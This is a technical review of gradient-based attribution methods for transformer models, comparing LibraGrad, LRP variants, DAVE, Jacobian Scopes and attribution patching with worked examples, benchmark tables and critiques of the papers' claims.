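| Attention | attention weights × values | hold the attention weights constant |
| GELU and SiLU | input × gate | hold the gate constant |
| LayerNorm | centred input ÷ standard deviation | hold the denominator constant |
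| SwiGLU | branch 1 × branch 2 | halve the gradient of each branch |

In PyTorch, holding a quantity constant takes a single call to `detach`. The changes make FullGrad complete on transformers and add no computation.

The choice between the two repairs depends on whether both factors are FullGrad-complete. If they are, the ordinary gradient counts the output twice, and halving each gradient corrects the total while keeping information from both. If one factor is a softmax, a gate or a reciprocal, its own attributions don't sum to its output, so halving would not help, and LibraGrad gives the other factor all the credit.

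Completeness doesn't determine these choices, because for two complete branches, any weights $a$ and $b$ with $a+b=1$ give the right total, including 1 and 0. Mehri and colleagues choose one half for each because the condition "naturally suggests" it, so we can only judge by experiment whether the choice is good.

The repair makes predictions about small input changes less accurate. For example, the tangent to $x^2$ at $x=3$ is $6x-9$, while holding one factor constant gives the line $3x$. Both lines equal 9 at $x=3$. The tangent predicts the effect of small changes correctly, but its constant term, −9, isn't attributed to any input. The line $3x$ attributes the full 9 to $x$ but predicts only half the effect of a small change. In attention, a token can affect the output because its query or key changes the attention weights, but holding those weights constant gives the token no credit for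 that effect.

### How much the repairs help

Mehri and colleagues tested LibraGrad on eight model families, with 1,000 images per dataset for the deletion tests and 5,000 for segmentation. In their deletion score, higher is better. The table gives averages over seven models, or six for GAE because they could not apply it to SigLIP.

| Method | Deletion, ordinary | Deletion, LibraGrad | Segmentation AP, ordinary | Segmentation AP, LibraGrad |
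|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 25.4 | | 38.3 | |
| Input×Gradient | 30.7 | 45.1 | 39.9 | 54.8 |
| HiResCAM | 34.2 | 50.6 | 48.5 | 65.1 |
| Grad-CAM+ | 39.8 | 46.7 | 49.0 | 56.5 |
| AttCAT | 43.4 | 63.5 | 45.6 | 62.4 |
| GAE | 48.7 | 51.5 | 56.4 | 64.0 |
| FullGrad+ | 40.6 | 64.2 | 43.4 | 67.9 |

Grad-CAM+ here means Grad-CAM maps summed over layers. The methods that multiply token features by their gradients gained the most in the deletion test, as the LayerNorm argument predicts. On ViT-L, HiResCAM without LibraGrad did worse than a random order (25.7 against 29.5), and LibraGrad raised its score to 49.0. GAE gained little, probably because it multiplies gradients by attention weights rather than by the token vectors that LayerNorm rescales.

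The gains also appeared on MLP-Mixer, an image model without attention. On FunnyBirds, a set of synthetic birds made for testing explanations, LibraGrad improved six of FullGrad+'s seven scores on ViT-Base and left the seventh at 99.7. In a test that removes single parts of the bird, the score rose from 55.4 to 69.4.

These improvements have a few exceptions, although the paper describes them as universal. In the main deletion table, LibraGrad helped in 53 of 54 comparisons. The exception is TokenTM, a relative of GAE, which fell from 39.6 to 38.3 on the model BEiT2-L. In segmentation, LibraGrad helped in 51 of 54. The largest drop was for Grad-CAM+ on DeiT3-H, from 60.3 to 46.7, and Grad-CAM+ also fell on SigLIP-L, from 44.3 to 41.7. On DeiT3-H, LibraGrad improved Grad-CAM+ in the deletion test, from 44.5 to 48.7, so the maps became less plausible but more faithful. On bone X-rays, LibraGrad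 lowered Input×Gradient's score from 25.5 to 21.6 in the deletion test itself, so differences between the two kinds of test can't explain that drop.

A second claim is that methods designed for transformers become unnecessary once the gradients are repaired. FullGrad+ with LibraGrad has the best average in both tests. But AttCAT with LibraGrad, which also uses attention weights, is less than a point behind in deletion, and in segmentation FullGrad+ comes first on only two of the seven models. The comparison also leaves out LeGrad. I read the table as showing that repairing the gradients matters more than choosing among several good ways of using them.

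### Integrated Gradients and the step near zero

Integrated Gradients is complete without any change to the backward pass, at least in theory, so it looks like an alternative to LibraGrad. In practice, its sum misses the abrupt change that LayerNorm causes near zero. To see how much is lost, let the path run from zero to the vector (3, 3, 1, 1), with $\varepsilon=10^{-6}$. At a fraction $\alpha$ of the way, the first normalised entry is

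$$\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{\alpha^2+\varepsilon}},$$

which is already 0.995 at $\alpha=0.01$. A sum over 50 evenly spaced points takes its first gradient at $\alpha=0.02$, after nearly all of the rise. It recovers about 0.003 of an output of 1. Even 1,000 points recover only about half. Mehri and colleagues prove the general version, which is that for any fixed number of steps, the sum for a LayerNorm approaches zero as $\varepsilon$ does.

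They also averaged other methods' gradients along the same path, to test whether integration could improve attribution methods in general. On ViT-L, with maps for the predicted class, this lowered the deletion score of six of the eight methods. GAE's score fell from 51.8 to 43.6, while LibraGrad raised it to 55.4. The paper concludes that LibraGrad vastly outperforms integration. For plain Input×Gradient, however, LibraGrad scored higher than integration with the predicted class (40.5 against 35.9) but slightly lower with the true class (45.9 against 46.3).

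### When one repair makes things worse

Mehri and colleagues removed the repairs one at a time from FullGrad+ on EVA2-S, a small vision transformer that uses SwiGLU.

| Version | Deletion (high is good) | Segmentation AP (high) |
|---|---|---|
| All repairs | 71.7 | 79.4 |
| Without the GELU/SiLU repair | 71.6 | 79.3 |
| Without bias terms | 71.5 | 79.2 |
| Without the SwiGLU repair | 67.0 | 71.1 |
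| Without the attention repair | 65.2 | 72.2 |
| Without the LayerNorm repair | 49.9 | 72.1 |
| Without the LayerNorm and attention repairs | 61.2 | 66.2 |
| No repairs | 48.0 | 51.5 |

The activation repair and the bias terms have little effect, so an implementation can leave them out. Oddly, removing the LayerNorm repair worsens the deletion test result by 21.8 points, but removing the attention repair as well recovers 11.3 of those points.

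Four of these versions form a two-by-two ablation, with the SwiGLU and activation repairs always on:

| | LayerNorm not repaired | LayerNorm repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Attention not repaired | 61.2 | 65.2 |
| Attention repaired | 49.9 | 71.7 |

Repairing attention lowers the score by 11.3 points without the LayerNorm repair but raises it by 6.5 points with that repair. The interaction is $71.7-65.2-49.9+61.2=+17.8$, far more than the reported standard deviations of 0.1 could produce. In segmentation the interaction is only +1.3, and each repair helps with or without the other. Someone who tuned the backward pass on segmentation scores would therefore not see that repairing attention alone can do harm.

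The paper doesn't mention this reversal in its conclusions from the ablation. One possible cause is a sign error that LayerNorm and the residual connection create together. Suppose a token starts as (1, 3, 1, 1) and a later layer adds (2, 0, 0, 0), which gives the vector (3, 3, 1, 1) from the earlier example. The ordinary gradient there is (0.5, −0.5, 0, 0), so the addition gets an attribution of 1 and the starting vector gets −1. The two must cancel because the total is zero, so the more a later layer's addition supports the class, the more negative the attribution of the vector it was added to. An earlier version of the paper by Mehri and colleagues makes a related point, that ordinary gradients assign "counterproductive negative signals" to denominators. If repairing attention makes the gradient a cleaner measure of those additions, it would also make the early maps more consistently wrong.

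This is a guess. FullGrad+ also includes bias terms, which complicate the interpretation, and even the worst version scores far above a random order (21.2). Comparing the signs of the maps layer by layer, with and without the attention repair, would test the guess.

The interaction also weakens the paper's conclusion that LayerNorm is the most important factor. The LayerNorm repair adds 21.8 points when every other repair is in place, but only 4.0 when attention is unrepaired. The SwiGLU and activation repairs together add 13.2 points to the version with no repairs. Which repair looks most important depends on the order we add them in, and the ablation covers only one model. The results more clearly support repairing attention only together with LayerNorm.

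### How LRP treats attention

LRP reached some of the same rules earlier. In a linear layer with weights $W_{ij}$, each input receives relevance in proportion to what it contributed:

$$R_i=\sum_j\frac{x_iW_{ij}}{\sum_k x_kW_{kj}}\,R_j .$$

Implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. In a purely linear network, the result equals Input×Gradient.

Attention isn't linear, so LRP needs an extra rule for it. *XAI for Transformers* (Ali et al.) holds the attention weights fixed and sends all the relevance to the values. This rule, known as conservative propagation or CP-LRP, is the same as LibraGrad's attention repair. The paper also treats LayerNorm's denominator as a constant, so LibraGrad's main additions are the gates, the halving and the biases.

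AttnLRP, which Achtibat and colleagues proposed in 2024, objects that conservative propagation ignores how the model chose its attention weights. As You, Zeng and colleagues (2025) describe it in *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*, AttnLRP works in three steps:

1. Split the relevance of the attention output equally between the weights and the values.
2. Pass the weights' half back through the softmax to the match numbers $Z$, with the rule $R_{Z_i}=Z_i\bigl(R_{A_i}-A_i\sum_jR_{A_j}\bigr)$.
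3. Split the relevance of each match number equally between the query and the key.

In the two-token head, conservative propagation assigns 1.462 and −0.269 to the two values. AttnLRP assigns them half as much, 0.731 and −0.134, and assigns the same amounts to the two attention weights. The softmax rule then assigns 0.295 to the first match number and 0 to the second, because the second match number is zero. The attention weights received 0.597 in total, so about half of that is lost in the softmax.

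The rule's result also depends on an arbitrary offset in the match numbers. Adding 1 to both doesn't change the model's output, because the softmax depends only on the difference between them, but it changes the relevance from (0.295, 0) to (0.590, −0.295).

### A comparison with leave-one-out

You et al. compared both rules with leave-one-out, which removes one token at a time and measures how far the logit falls. Leave-one-out needs a forward pass for every token, but its result depends only on the function the model computes, not on how the code implements it.

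AttnLRP's attributions depend on how the multiplications are grouped. For example, let $x_1x_2x_3$ have the input values 2, 3 and 4, so the output is 24. If the program computes $(x_1x_2)x_3$, splitting relevance equally at each multiplication gives the inputs 6, 6 and 12. If it computes $x_1(x_2x_3)$, they get 12, 6 and 6. LibraGrad's halving divides credit in the same way, so it has the same weakness when products are nested.

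Leave-one-out gives 24 to each input, because setting any of them to zero removes the whole output. Ordinary Input×Gradient also gives 24 to each. Its total of 72 is three times too large, and yet every attribution correctly predicts the effect of removing that input. So overcounting is an error only if we want the attributions to add up. For someone who wants to know what happens when a single input disappears, the unrepaired gradient is exactly right here. (It isn't for $x\cdot x$, where removing the input costs 9 and Input×Gradient gives 18.)

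To test whether the arrangement matters in a trained network, You and colleagues built two versions of a small attention network without a softmax. The versions had the same weights and computed the same function but multiplied their matrices in a different order. On images of handwritten digits, AttnLRP's maps for the two versions had a correlation of 0.79 with each other, and correlations of 0.07 and −0.07 with leave-one-out. Integrated Gradients gave identical maps for both versions, but these had a correlation of −0.37 with leave-one-out, so a method that doesn't depend on the arrangement can still produce unfaithful maps.

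The next experiments used BERT, fine-tuned on single sentences (SST) and film reviews (IMDB). The last column shows the gap between two curves, one for removing the least relevant words first and the other for removing the most relevant words first. A wider gap is better.

| Dataset | Method | Correlation with leave-one-out | Gap in the removal tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST | Conservative LRP | 0.52 | 0.79 |
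| SST | AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 |
| SST | Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| IMDB | Conservative LRP | 0.26 | 6.75 |
| IMDB | AttnLRP | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| IMDB | Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 3.14 |

On SST, conservative LRP agreed with leave-one-out much better than AttnLRP did, but the two rules were practically tied on IMDB. You et al. suggest that the words in longer reviews overlap more in what they convey. In the removal tests, each rule did better on one dataset. On SST, AttnLRP was better at finding the words that mattered most, and conservative LRP was better at finding those that mattered least.

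Leave-one-out itself did badly in the IMDB removal tests, with a gap less than half as wide as either LRP rule's. Removing one word from a long review hardly changes the model's output if other words carry the same sentiment, so leave-one-out ranks all of these words too low. It is a reasonable reference for the effect of single removals, but a higher correlation with it doesn't make a method better at ranking words for removal in groups.

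You and colleagues also switched from AttnLRP to conservative LRP in only some of BERT's 12 layers. Agreement with leave-one-out improved most in the middle and later layers, with peaks around layers 6 and 10 on SST, while AttnLRP's rule could be better in earlier layers. They blame AttnLRP's softmax rule because it spreads relevance evenly when all the match numbers are similar, even if none of the tokens matters. The rule also relies on a local approximation that can miss the effect of completely removing a token. But conservative LRP drops both the softmax step and the equal split between weights and values, so the experiment doesn't separate the effects of these two changes.

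Results on images are just as mixed. In the deletion tests by Mehri and colleagues, AttnLRP beat conservative LRP on five of seven vision transformers and averaged 44.9 against 39.8, but on DeiT3-H it lost by 40.7 to 56.3. Input×Gradient with LibraGrad, which holds the attention weights fixed like conservative LRP, averaged 45.1. A method can therefore do well without sending relevance through the softmax, though doing so isn't reliably harmful.

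### Attributing to positions

A transformer's input also includes positions, and LRP methods had left them out. Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting LRP*, treat each input as a pair of a token and its position. If the model adds a learned position embedding $P_i$ to the token embedding $E_i$, relevance divides in proportion to the two:

$$R(P_i)=P_i\,\frac{R(z_i)}{P_i+E_i+\epsilon},\qquad z_i=P_i+E_i .$$

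Leaving out the first part breaks conservation, much as leaving out the biases breaks FullGrad completeness.

Many language models, including LLaMA, instead use rotary encodings, which rotate each query and key in every layer by an angle that depends on the token's position. The method, called PA-LRP, sends half the relevance of the rotated queries and half that of the rotated keys to the rotations. For each token, it then adds up the positive parts of the token's relevance and of its position's relevance in every layer. For rotary encodings, this can't work under conservative propagation, which gives queries and keys no relevance.

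On three sizes of DeiT, a family of vision transformers, Bakish and colleagues compared PA-LRP with AttnLRP, on which it builds:

| Model and class | Negative test, AttnLRP | Negative test, PA-LRP | Positive test, AttnLRP | Positive test, PA-LRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, predicted | 52.19 | 54.97 | 10.78 | 9.92 |
| Base, true | 47.52 | 50.17 | 8.03 | 9.24 |
| Small, predicted | 50.66 | 53.48 | 10.51 | 9.14 |
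| Small, true | 45.11 | 47.95 | 9.76 | 8.48 |
| Tiny, predicted | 43.83 | 50.13 | 2.80 | 3.58 |
| Tiny, true | 37.50 | 42.57 | 2.50 | 3.21 |

PA-LRP had the best score on every negative test, where higher is better, but not on three of the six positive tests, where lower is better. Its maps are less patchy and cover more of the object, so the negative test removes useful patches later, but the maps don't always rank the most important patches first. Their overlap with object outlines was also 1.3 to 3.1 IoU points higher.

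On LLaMA-2 7B fine-tuned on film reviews, the area under the activation curve (higher is better) rose from 0.779 to 0.796. Relevance from positions alone scored 0.771, almost as high as AttnLRP. Bakish and colleagues see this as evidence that positions carry a distinct and important signal.

The paper's ablation suggests that part of the gain comes from clipping and from summing over layers. Without the step that adds up only the positive parts from each layer, PA-LRP scored 0.759, below AttnLRP. It still did better than AttnLRP on a second measure, which tracks the squared error in the model's output (7.12 against 7.63, where lower is better). The fair comparison would be AttnLRP with the same clipping and summing but without positions, and the paper doesn't report one.

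### Averaging the repaired gradient

Wróbel, Gairola and colleagues start from the observation that most layers of a vision transformer multiply their input by something that itself depends on the input. In *DAVE* (Wróbel, Gairola and colleagues, 2026), they write a layer as $F(X)=L(X)X+B$, where $L(X)$ stands for the attention weights, the gates or the division in LayerNorm. Its derivative has two parts:

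$$DF=\underbrace{L(X)}_{\text{effective transformation}}+\underbrace{\bigl(DL(X)\bigr)X}_{\text{operator variation}} .$$

The effective transformation is what the layer does to this input. The operator variation is how that transformation would change if the input changed, and it can be very noisy. For example, suppose a layer multiplies $x$ by $1+0.01\sin(1000x)$. The multiplier stays between 0.99 and 1.01, but near $x=1$ its derivative can swing between about −10 and 10 with a tiny change in $x$.

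DAVE drops the operator variation, which amounts to holding the attention weights, gates and LayerNorm denominators constant. Up to this point it matches LibraGrad on a standard ViT. But the remaining map still shows a grid pattern from the image patches, so DAVE adds an averaging step:

$$\mathrm{DAVE}(x)=x\odot\mathbb E_{\tau,\epsilon}\Bigl[\tau^{-1}\bigl(W(\tau(x+\epsilon))\bigr)\Bigr].$$

Here $W$ is the effective transformation of the whole network for the chosen logit, $\epsilon$ is random noise, and $\tau$ rotates the image by up to 20 degrees, shifts it by up to a tenth of its size and flips it half the time. The method computes $W$ for each altered image, undoes $\tau$ on the result and averages over 50 samples. The patch grid doesn't move with the image, so averaging blurs it out, while evidence that moves with the object remains. The maps have one value per pixel instead of one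 per patch, but the method requires 50 forward and backward passes.

Wróbel and colleagues tested localisation by joining four ImageNet images of different classes into a two-by-two grid. For each class, they measured the percentage of positive attribution that fell on that class's image. Attribution spread evenly over the grid would score 25%.

| Method | ViT-B | DeiT-B | DeiT-III-B | DINO-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
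| Input×Gradient | 32.67 | 30.25 | 30.01 | 33.28 |
| SmoothGrad | 34.27 | 30.18 | 31.48 | 33.13 |
| LeGrad | 47.71 | 42.58 | 34.62 | 28.96 |
| Transformer Attribution | 54.98 | 55.47 | 52.27 | 49.99 |
| AttnLRP | 58.40 | 54.63 | 53.84 | 37.49 |
| DAVE | 60.19 | 63.52 | 65.76 | 51.33 |

DAVE came first on all four models, by between 1.3 and 11.9 points. It also put the largest share of its attribution inside object boxes on three of the four. On ViT-B, Transformer Attribution did better, with 80.82% against 78.60%. (The paper abbreviates Transformer Attribution as C-LRP, which is easy to confuse with conservative LRP.)

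Both tests measure where the attribution falls, but the grid test is better evidence of faithfulness than the box test, because a good classifier has little reason to use a picture of a different class as evidence. The paper's only removal test is a negative one, which deletes the least important pixels first. DAVE's curves stayed highest on the two models shown, ViT-B and DeiT-III-B. Checking whether the model depends most on DAVE's top-ranked pixels would require a positive test.

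The scores also don't separate the effect of the changed backward pass from that of the averaging, because the paper compares the intermediate stages only in pictures. SmoothGrad's poor results suggest that averaging ordinary gradients over noise isn't enough, but SmoothGrad doesn't rotate or shift the image. B-cos networks provide better evidence because their built-in explanations already use the effective transformation, so any gain from DAVE must come mainly from averaging. On two B-cos transformers, DAVE raised the grid score from 79.67 to 84.00 and from 87.66 to 88.43. For ordinary transformers, a comparison with LibraGrad would settle the question, since LibraGrad makes nearly the same change to the backward pass in a single run, but Wróbel and colleagues don't include one.

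## Do the same choices matter for language models and for a model's internal parts?

A language model produces a new score to explain for every token it writes, so explaining a 20-token translation takes 20 maps. Each map covers the source sentence and the part of the translation already written, because both influence the next token.

Anyone applying gradient-based attribution to text also has to choose which number to differentiate, how to reduce each word's gradient to a single attribution, and often which baseline stands for a missing word.

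### One number per word

The gradient with respect to a word's embedding $x$ is a vector $g$ of the same length. Its norm $\lVert g\rVert$ is the fastest rate at which the score can change when the embedding moves in any direction. The dot product $x\cdot g$ is Input×Gradient, which estimates how far the score would fall if the embedding shrank to zero. Two-dimensional embeddings are enough to show that these can rank words in opposite orders:

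| | Word A | Word B | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (1, 1) | (2, 0) | |
| Gradient | (3, −3) | (1, 0) | |
| Norm of the gradient | 4.24 | 1 | A |
| Embedding · gradient | 0 | 2 | B |
| Norm of the entry-by-entry product | 4.24 | 2 | A |

A small change to word A's embedding can change the score a lot, but shrinking the embedding has no effect to first order, because the gradient is perpendicular to the line from the embedding to zero. The method in the last row multiplies entry by entry, as Input×Gradient does, but takes the norm of the result instead of its sum. This discards the signs, and A ranks first again.

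Summing the gradient's entries is a poor alternative. The sum measures how the output changes when every entry of the embedding rises by the same amount, and LayerNorm removes that change by subtracting the mean. In GPT-2, every part of the network that reads a token's vector applies LayerNorm first, so the sum is zero for every token.

The dot product also implicitly compares each word with a baseline, an all-zero embedding that doesn't represent a word. If we instead use a real word with embedding $(0,1)$ as the baseline, A gets $(1,0)\cdot(3,-3)=3$ and B gets $(2,-1)\cdot(1,0)=2$, so A moves to first place without any change to the model or its gradients.

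### Finding the subject of a verb

In *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) compared several of these choices on a grammar task. In "the keys to the cabinet are", for example, the verb must agree with "keys", not "cabinet". They collected 29,000 samples from natural text and used a parser to find each verb's subject. The score was the logit of the verb form the model preferred minus the logit of the opposite form, such as "are" minus "is". A good map should rank the subject highly for this score, at least when the model chooses the right form, and they kept only the samples where it did.

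They tested the gradient norm, Input×Gradient, two LRP variants and ALTI-Logit. For the gradient norm, they tried two versions and reported the better one. ALTI-Logit uses no gradients. It splits the vector behind the prediction into what each layer added, then traces the attention layers' contributions back to the input words, treating the attention weights as constants. It doesn't trace the MLPs' contributions further.

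The table gives the mean reciprocal rank. A sentence scores 1 if the subject ranks first, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third, and so on.

| Method | BERT base | BERT large | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 XL | Llama 1B | Llama 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.149 | 0.149 | 0.360 | 0.360 | 0.326 | 0.326 |
| Input×Gradient | 0.316 | 0.249 | 0.353 | 0.408 | 0.407 | 0.413 |
| Gradient norm | 0.718 | 0.551 | 0.551 | 0.546 | 0.366 | 0.311 |
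| Conservative LRP | 0.637 | 0.521 | 0.706 | 0.754 | 0.533 | 0.622 |
| AttnLRP | 0.705 | 0.580 | 0.634 | 0.658 | 0.814 | 0.764 |
| ALTI-Logit | | | 0.808 | 0.852 | 0.623 | 0.557 |

The norm did much better than the signed product on BERT and GPT-2. On Llama, the product did slightly better, but both were close to a random ranking.

Signed products can work for text. Arras and colleagues prove that both LRP variants are equivalent to Input×Gradient with an altered backward pass, so all three methods use signed products and differ only in the backward pass. Altering that pass doubled the score on the small GPT-2, from 0.353 to 0.706, and AttnLRP also doubled the score on the smaller Llama. With either alteration, the signed product beat the norm on all four GPT-2 and Llama models. The main weakness of Input×Gradient here was therefore probably the gradient, not the multiplication.

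The best way to treat attention depended on the model family. Conservative LRP, which holds the attention weights constant, did better on GPT-2, while AttnLRP did better on BERT and Llama, by 0.28 on the smaller Llama. Arras and colleagues could not explain this, since the architectures share most of their components. A rule tuned on GPT-2 may therefore be a bad default for a newer model.

They also tested whether attributions are positive on the subject and zero or negative elsewhere. All the LRP and ALTI-Logit maps did worse than chance on this test. But other words, such as "many", can support a plural verb, so a positive attribution outside the subject isn't necessarily an error.

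Errors in the ground truth can affect scores more than the choice of method does. An earlier benchmark by Ferrando and colleagues treated the first subject in the sentence as the correct answer, even if it belonged to a different verb. On the small GPT-2, ALTI-Logit scored about 0.60 on that benchmark and 0.81 on the corrected version.

### Explaining a word, a distribution or the model's confidence

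Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026), in *Jacobian Scopes*, vary the number that is differentiated. Let $y$ be the final vector from which the model computes its next-token logits $Wy$, and let $J_t=\partial y/\partial x_t$ describe how it responds to the embedding of input token $t$. They choose a direction $v$ in the space of $y$ and define the token's attribution as

$$a_t=\lVert v^\top J_t\rVert .$$

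One backward pass from the number $v^\top y$, with $v$ held constant, gives the attributions of all tokens. The three versions of the method differ only in $v$:

- Semantic Scope uses the row of $W$ that belongs to one word. The result is the gradient norm of that word's logit.
- Temperature Scope uses the direction of $y$ itself and so explains the length of $y$. A longer $y$ scales up all the logits and makes the model more confident. For instance, doubling the logits (2, 1, 0) raises the top probability from 0.67 to 0.87.
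- Fisher Scope uses the direction in which a small change to $y$ alters the whole predicted distribution most.

The third version needs some mathematics, because we can't differentiate "the change in the distribution" directly. The usual measure of that change, the KL divergence, is zero when nothing has changed and positive otherwise. It is therefore at a minimum, where the gradient is zero for every token. The first term that doesn't vanish is quadratic, and it depends on the Fisher information matrix

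$$F=W^\top\bigl(\mathrm{diag}(p)-pp^\top\bigr)W,$$

where $p$ holds the predicted probabilities. Fisher Scope sets $v$ to the leading eigenvector of $F$. Using the top 256 eigenvectors instead of one improved the results only marginally on LLaMA-3.2 1B, at 256 times the number of backward passes.

If only two words are plausible, with output rows $w_1$ and $w_2$ and probabilities $q$ and $1-q$, the matrix reduces to

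$$F=q(1-q)(w_1-w_2)(w_1-w_2)^\top .$$

Its leading eigenvector points along $w_1-w_2$, so Fisher Scope gives, up to scale, the norm of the gradient of the difference between the two logits. The result is a contrastive explanation that doesn't require anyone to specify the competing token.

Liu and colleagues illustrate the difference with an Italian-to-English translation of Dante. When the model translated "mondo" as "world", Fisher Scope attributed the prediction to that one source word. For a phrase with no word-for-word equivalent, many English continuations were plausible, and the attribution spread over several source words. An attribution map for only one of those continuations would have depended on an arbitrary choice of which one to explain.

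For a quantitative test, they set the embeddings of the top-ranked 5%, 10% and 20% of tokens to zero and measured how far the log-probability of the correct next token fell. They used LAMBADA, where the last word of a passage depends on clues much earlier in the text, and German-to-English translation. The table shows the drop for the three larger models, where higher is better. (The paper writes the drops as negative numbers.)

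| Method | LLaMA 3B, LAMBADA | LLaMA 3B, translation | Qwen 3B, LAMBADA | Qwen 3B, translation | Gemma 4B, LAMBADA | Gemma 4B, translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.29 | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.69 | 0.61 | 1.39 | 1.12 | 1.50 | 1.34 |
| Input×Gradient | 1.12 | 0.77 | 1.39 | 1.11 | 1.70 | 1.17 |
| Semantic Scope | 1.16 | 0.78 | 1.34 | 1.01 | 1.78 | 1.06 |
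| Temperature Scope | 1.17 | 0.76 | 1.55 | 1.20 | 1.78 | 0.99 |
| Fisher Scope | 1.17 | 0.80 | 1.41 | 1.15 | 1.81 | 1.20 |

Across these and three smaller models, the best Scope significantly beat the best older method in 10 of 12 comparisons, and Integrated Gradients won one. This count slightly favors the Scopes because it uses the best of three Scopes but the best of only two serious baselines. Fisher Scope and Semantic Scope differ only in $v$, so comparing them isolates its effect. Fisher Scope did better in all 12 cases, by 0.01 to 0.14.

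Liu and colleagues find it surprising that Fisher Scope, which ignores the correct answer, does so well on a test of the correct answer's probability. In the two-word case, the gradient of $\log q$ with respect to $y$ is $(1-q)(w_1-w_2)$, which points in the same direction as Fisher Scope's $v$. This shared direction may explain Fisher Scope's result. Semantic Scope uses only $w_1$, so it misses the other word's effect on the probability. Liu and colleagues don't compare these methods with the gradient norm of the correct word's log-probability, which would be the natural baseline.

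The results don't settle whether to multiply by the embedding. Semantic Scope and Input×Gradient explain the same logit, and each did better in six comparisons. Multiplying helped in all four Qwen comparisons and hurt in all four LLaMA comparisons. For Gemma, it helped on translation and hurt on LAMBADA.

The LLaMA results also conflict with the grammar test. Arras and colleagues found that gradient norms on Llama-3.2 1B were hardly better than chance at finding the subject. On the same model, Semantic Scope's drop on LAMBADA was five times that of random removal (1.30 against 0.26). The tests use different texts and scores, but attention sinks may also contribute to the conflict. Liu and colleagues note that early tokens can get high attributions because they act as attention sinks, which receive a lot of attention whatever they mean. Zeroing such a token could damage almost any prediction,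 so ranking it highly would count as a success in the removal test but a mistake in the grammar test.

### Teaching a student model with attribution maps

Another way to judge a map is to see whether it helps someone predict what the model will do. Nourbakhsh, Lamsiyah and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation*, replaced the person with a second model:

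1. Take a trained translation model, the teacher, and compute a map for each sentence pair, with one row per source token and one column per token of the translation.
2. Train a new student model on 220,000 sentence pairs and feed the map into its attention, for example by multiplying the attention scores by it before the softmax.
3. Give the student new source sentences together with their maps, and measure its translations with BLEU, which counts short word sequences shared with a reference translation.

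The first two results columns below use maps from the teacher Marian-MT, and the last uses maps from the larger mBART. All three columns are for German-to-English translation with the multiplication rule. In the middle column, the student had to reproduce the teacher's translation instead of a human one.

| Map | Marian-MT, human translation | Marian-MT, teacher's translation | mBART, human translation |
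|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.8 | 54.6 | 26.1 |
| GradientSHAP | 29.1 | 59.7 | 24.9 |
| Input×Gradient | 33.7 | 66.5 | 28.2 |
| Gradient | 33.8 | 66.6 | 28.4 |
| Integrated Gradients | 35.4 | 67.3 | 28.8 |
| Input×Gradient at the last encoder layer | 37.7 | 70.0 | 32.2 |
| Attention | 45.8 | 75.4 | 39.0 |
| Value Zeroing | 45.8 | 74.2 | 51.4 |

Value Zeroing doesn't use gradients. It sets one token's value vector to zero and measures how much the vectors of other tokens change. GradientSHAP averages gradients over random baselines and noisy inputs. It did worst in all three columns, but the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the baselines from the effect of the noise.

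In the study, computing Input×Gradient at the encoder's last layer instead of at the embeddings added 3.4 to 5.8 BLEU points across three language pairs and two teachers. The study compared only these two ends of the encoder, so a middle layer might do better still.

Nourbakhsh and colleagues found that multiplying by the input made almost no difference, but they reduced each word's vector to its norm, which discards the signs. When they averaged the entries instead, the results were always worse. For Input×Gradient, the average ranks words in the same order as the dot product, so this is further evidence that signed products from an ordinary backward pass work poorly on text.

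I would not read the table as a ranking of faithfulness, though. The maps come from the translation that the student must produce, and the student receives them at test time. A map can therefore help by leaking the answer, for instance by showing which source word each target word corresponds to and in what order. Nourbakhsh and colleagues call this an oracle setting and treat the scores as relative. Random maps lowered the German score to 23.0 and nearly diagonal ones to 21.6, so the gains depend on the maps' content, but that content can be informative about the translation without accurately describing how the teacher produced it.

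The leak is more likely because of where the maps enter the student. Using the maps in the encoder's self-attention gave the best results, even though that attention relates source tokens to each other and the maps relate source tokens to target tokens. In the decoder's attention to the source, where the rows and columns match, most maps helped little or did harm. The researchers suspect this happens because the student's translation drifts from the fixed sequence the map was made for.

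Attention maps may also have an advantage because the student is a transformer. Nourbakhsh and colleagues trained another transformer to reconstruct each method's maps from the sentence pairs, and counted how many of each target word's top three source words it got right. Across methods, this count correlated with the student's BLEU score at 0.88 to 0.97. The most helpful maps were the ones a transformer could imitate most easily, but a faithful map isn't necessarily easy to imitate.

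### Attribution patching

The same mathematics applies to a model's internal parts. A circuit is a set of attention heads, MLPs or smaller units that together carry out a task. Researchers look for circuits by finding the components that matter most for an output.

Activation patching measures a component's effect directly by swapping its activation. Suppose a model reads "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" and predicts "Mary". We run the model on this base input and on a source input with other names, and store the component's outputs $h_b$ and $h_s$. We then run the base input again with $h_s$ in place of $h_b$ and measure how far the score $S$ falls. The score is usually the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of the source input's answer. This method needs a separate patched run for every component.

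Attribution patching estimates all these effects at once. To first order, the swap changes the score by

$$S(h_s)-S(h_b)\approx(h_s-h_b)\cdot\frac{\partial S}{\partial h}\bigg|_{h_b}.$$

The component's attribution is the estimated fall in the score, which has the opposite sign:

$$a=(h_b-h_s)\cdot\frac{\partial S}{\partial h}\bigg|_{h_b}.$$

Two forward passes give $h_b$ and $h_s$ for every component, and one backward pass gives all the gradients. With $h_s=0$, the formula is ordinary Input×Gradient on a hidden layer. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) point out in *Matryoshka Attribution* that interpretability researchers rediscovered and renamed this method. The one real improvement is that the baseline is now an activation the model produces on a similar input instead of a vector of zeros.

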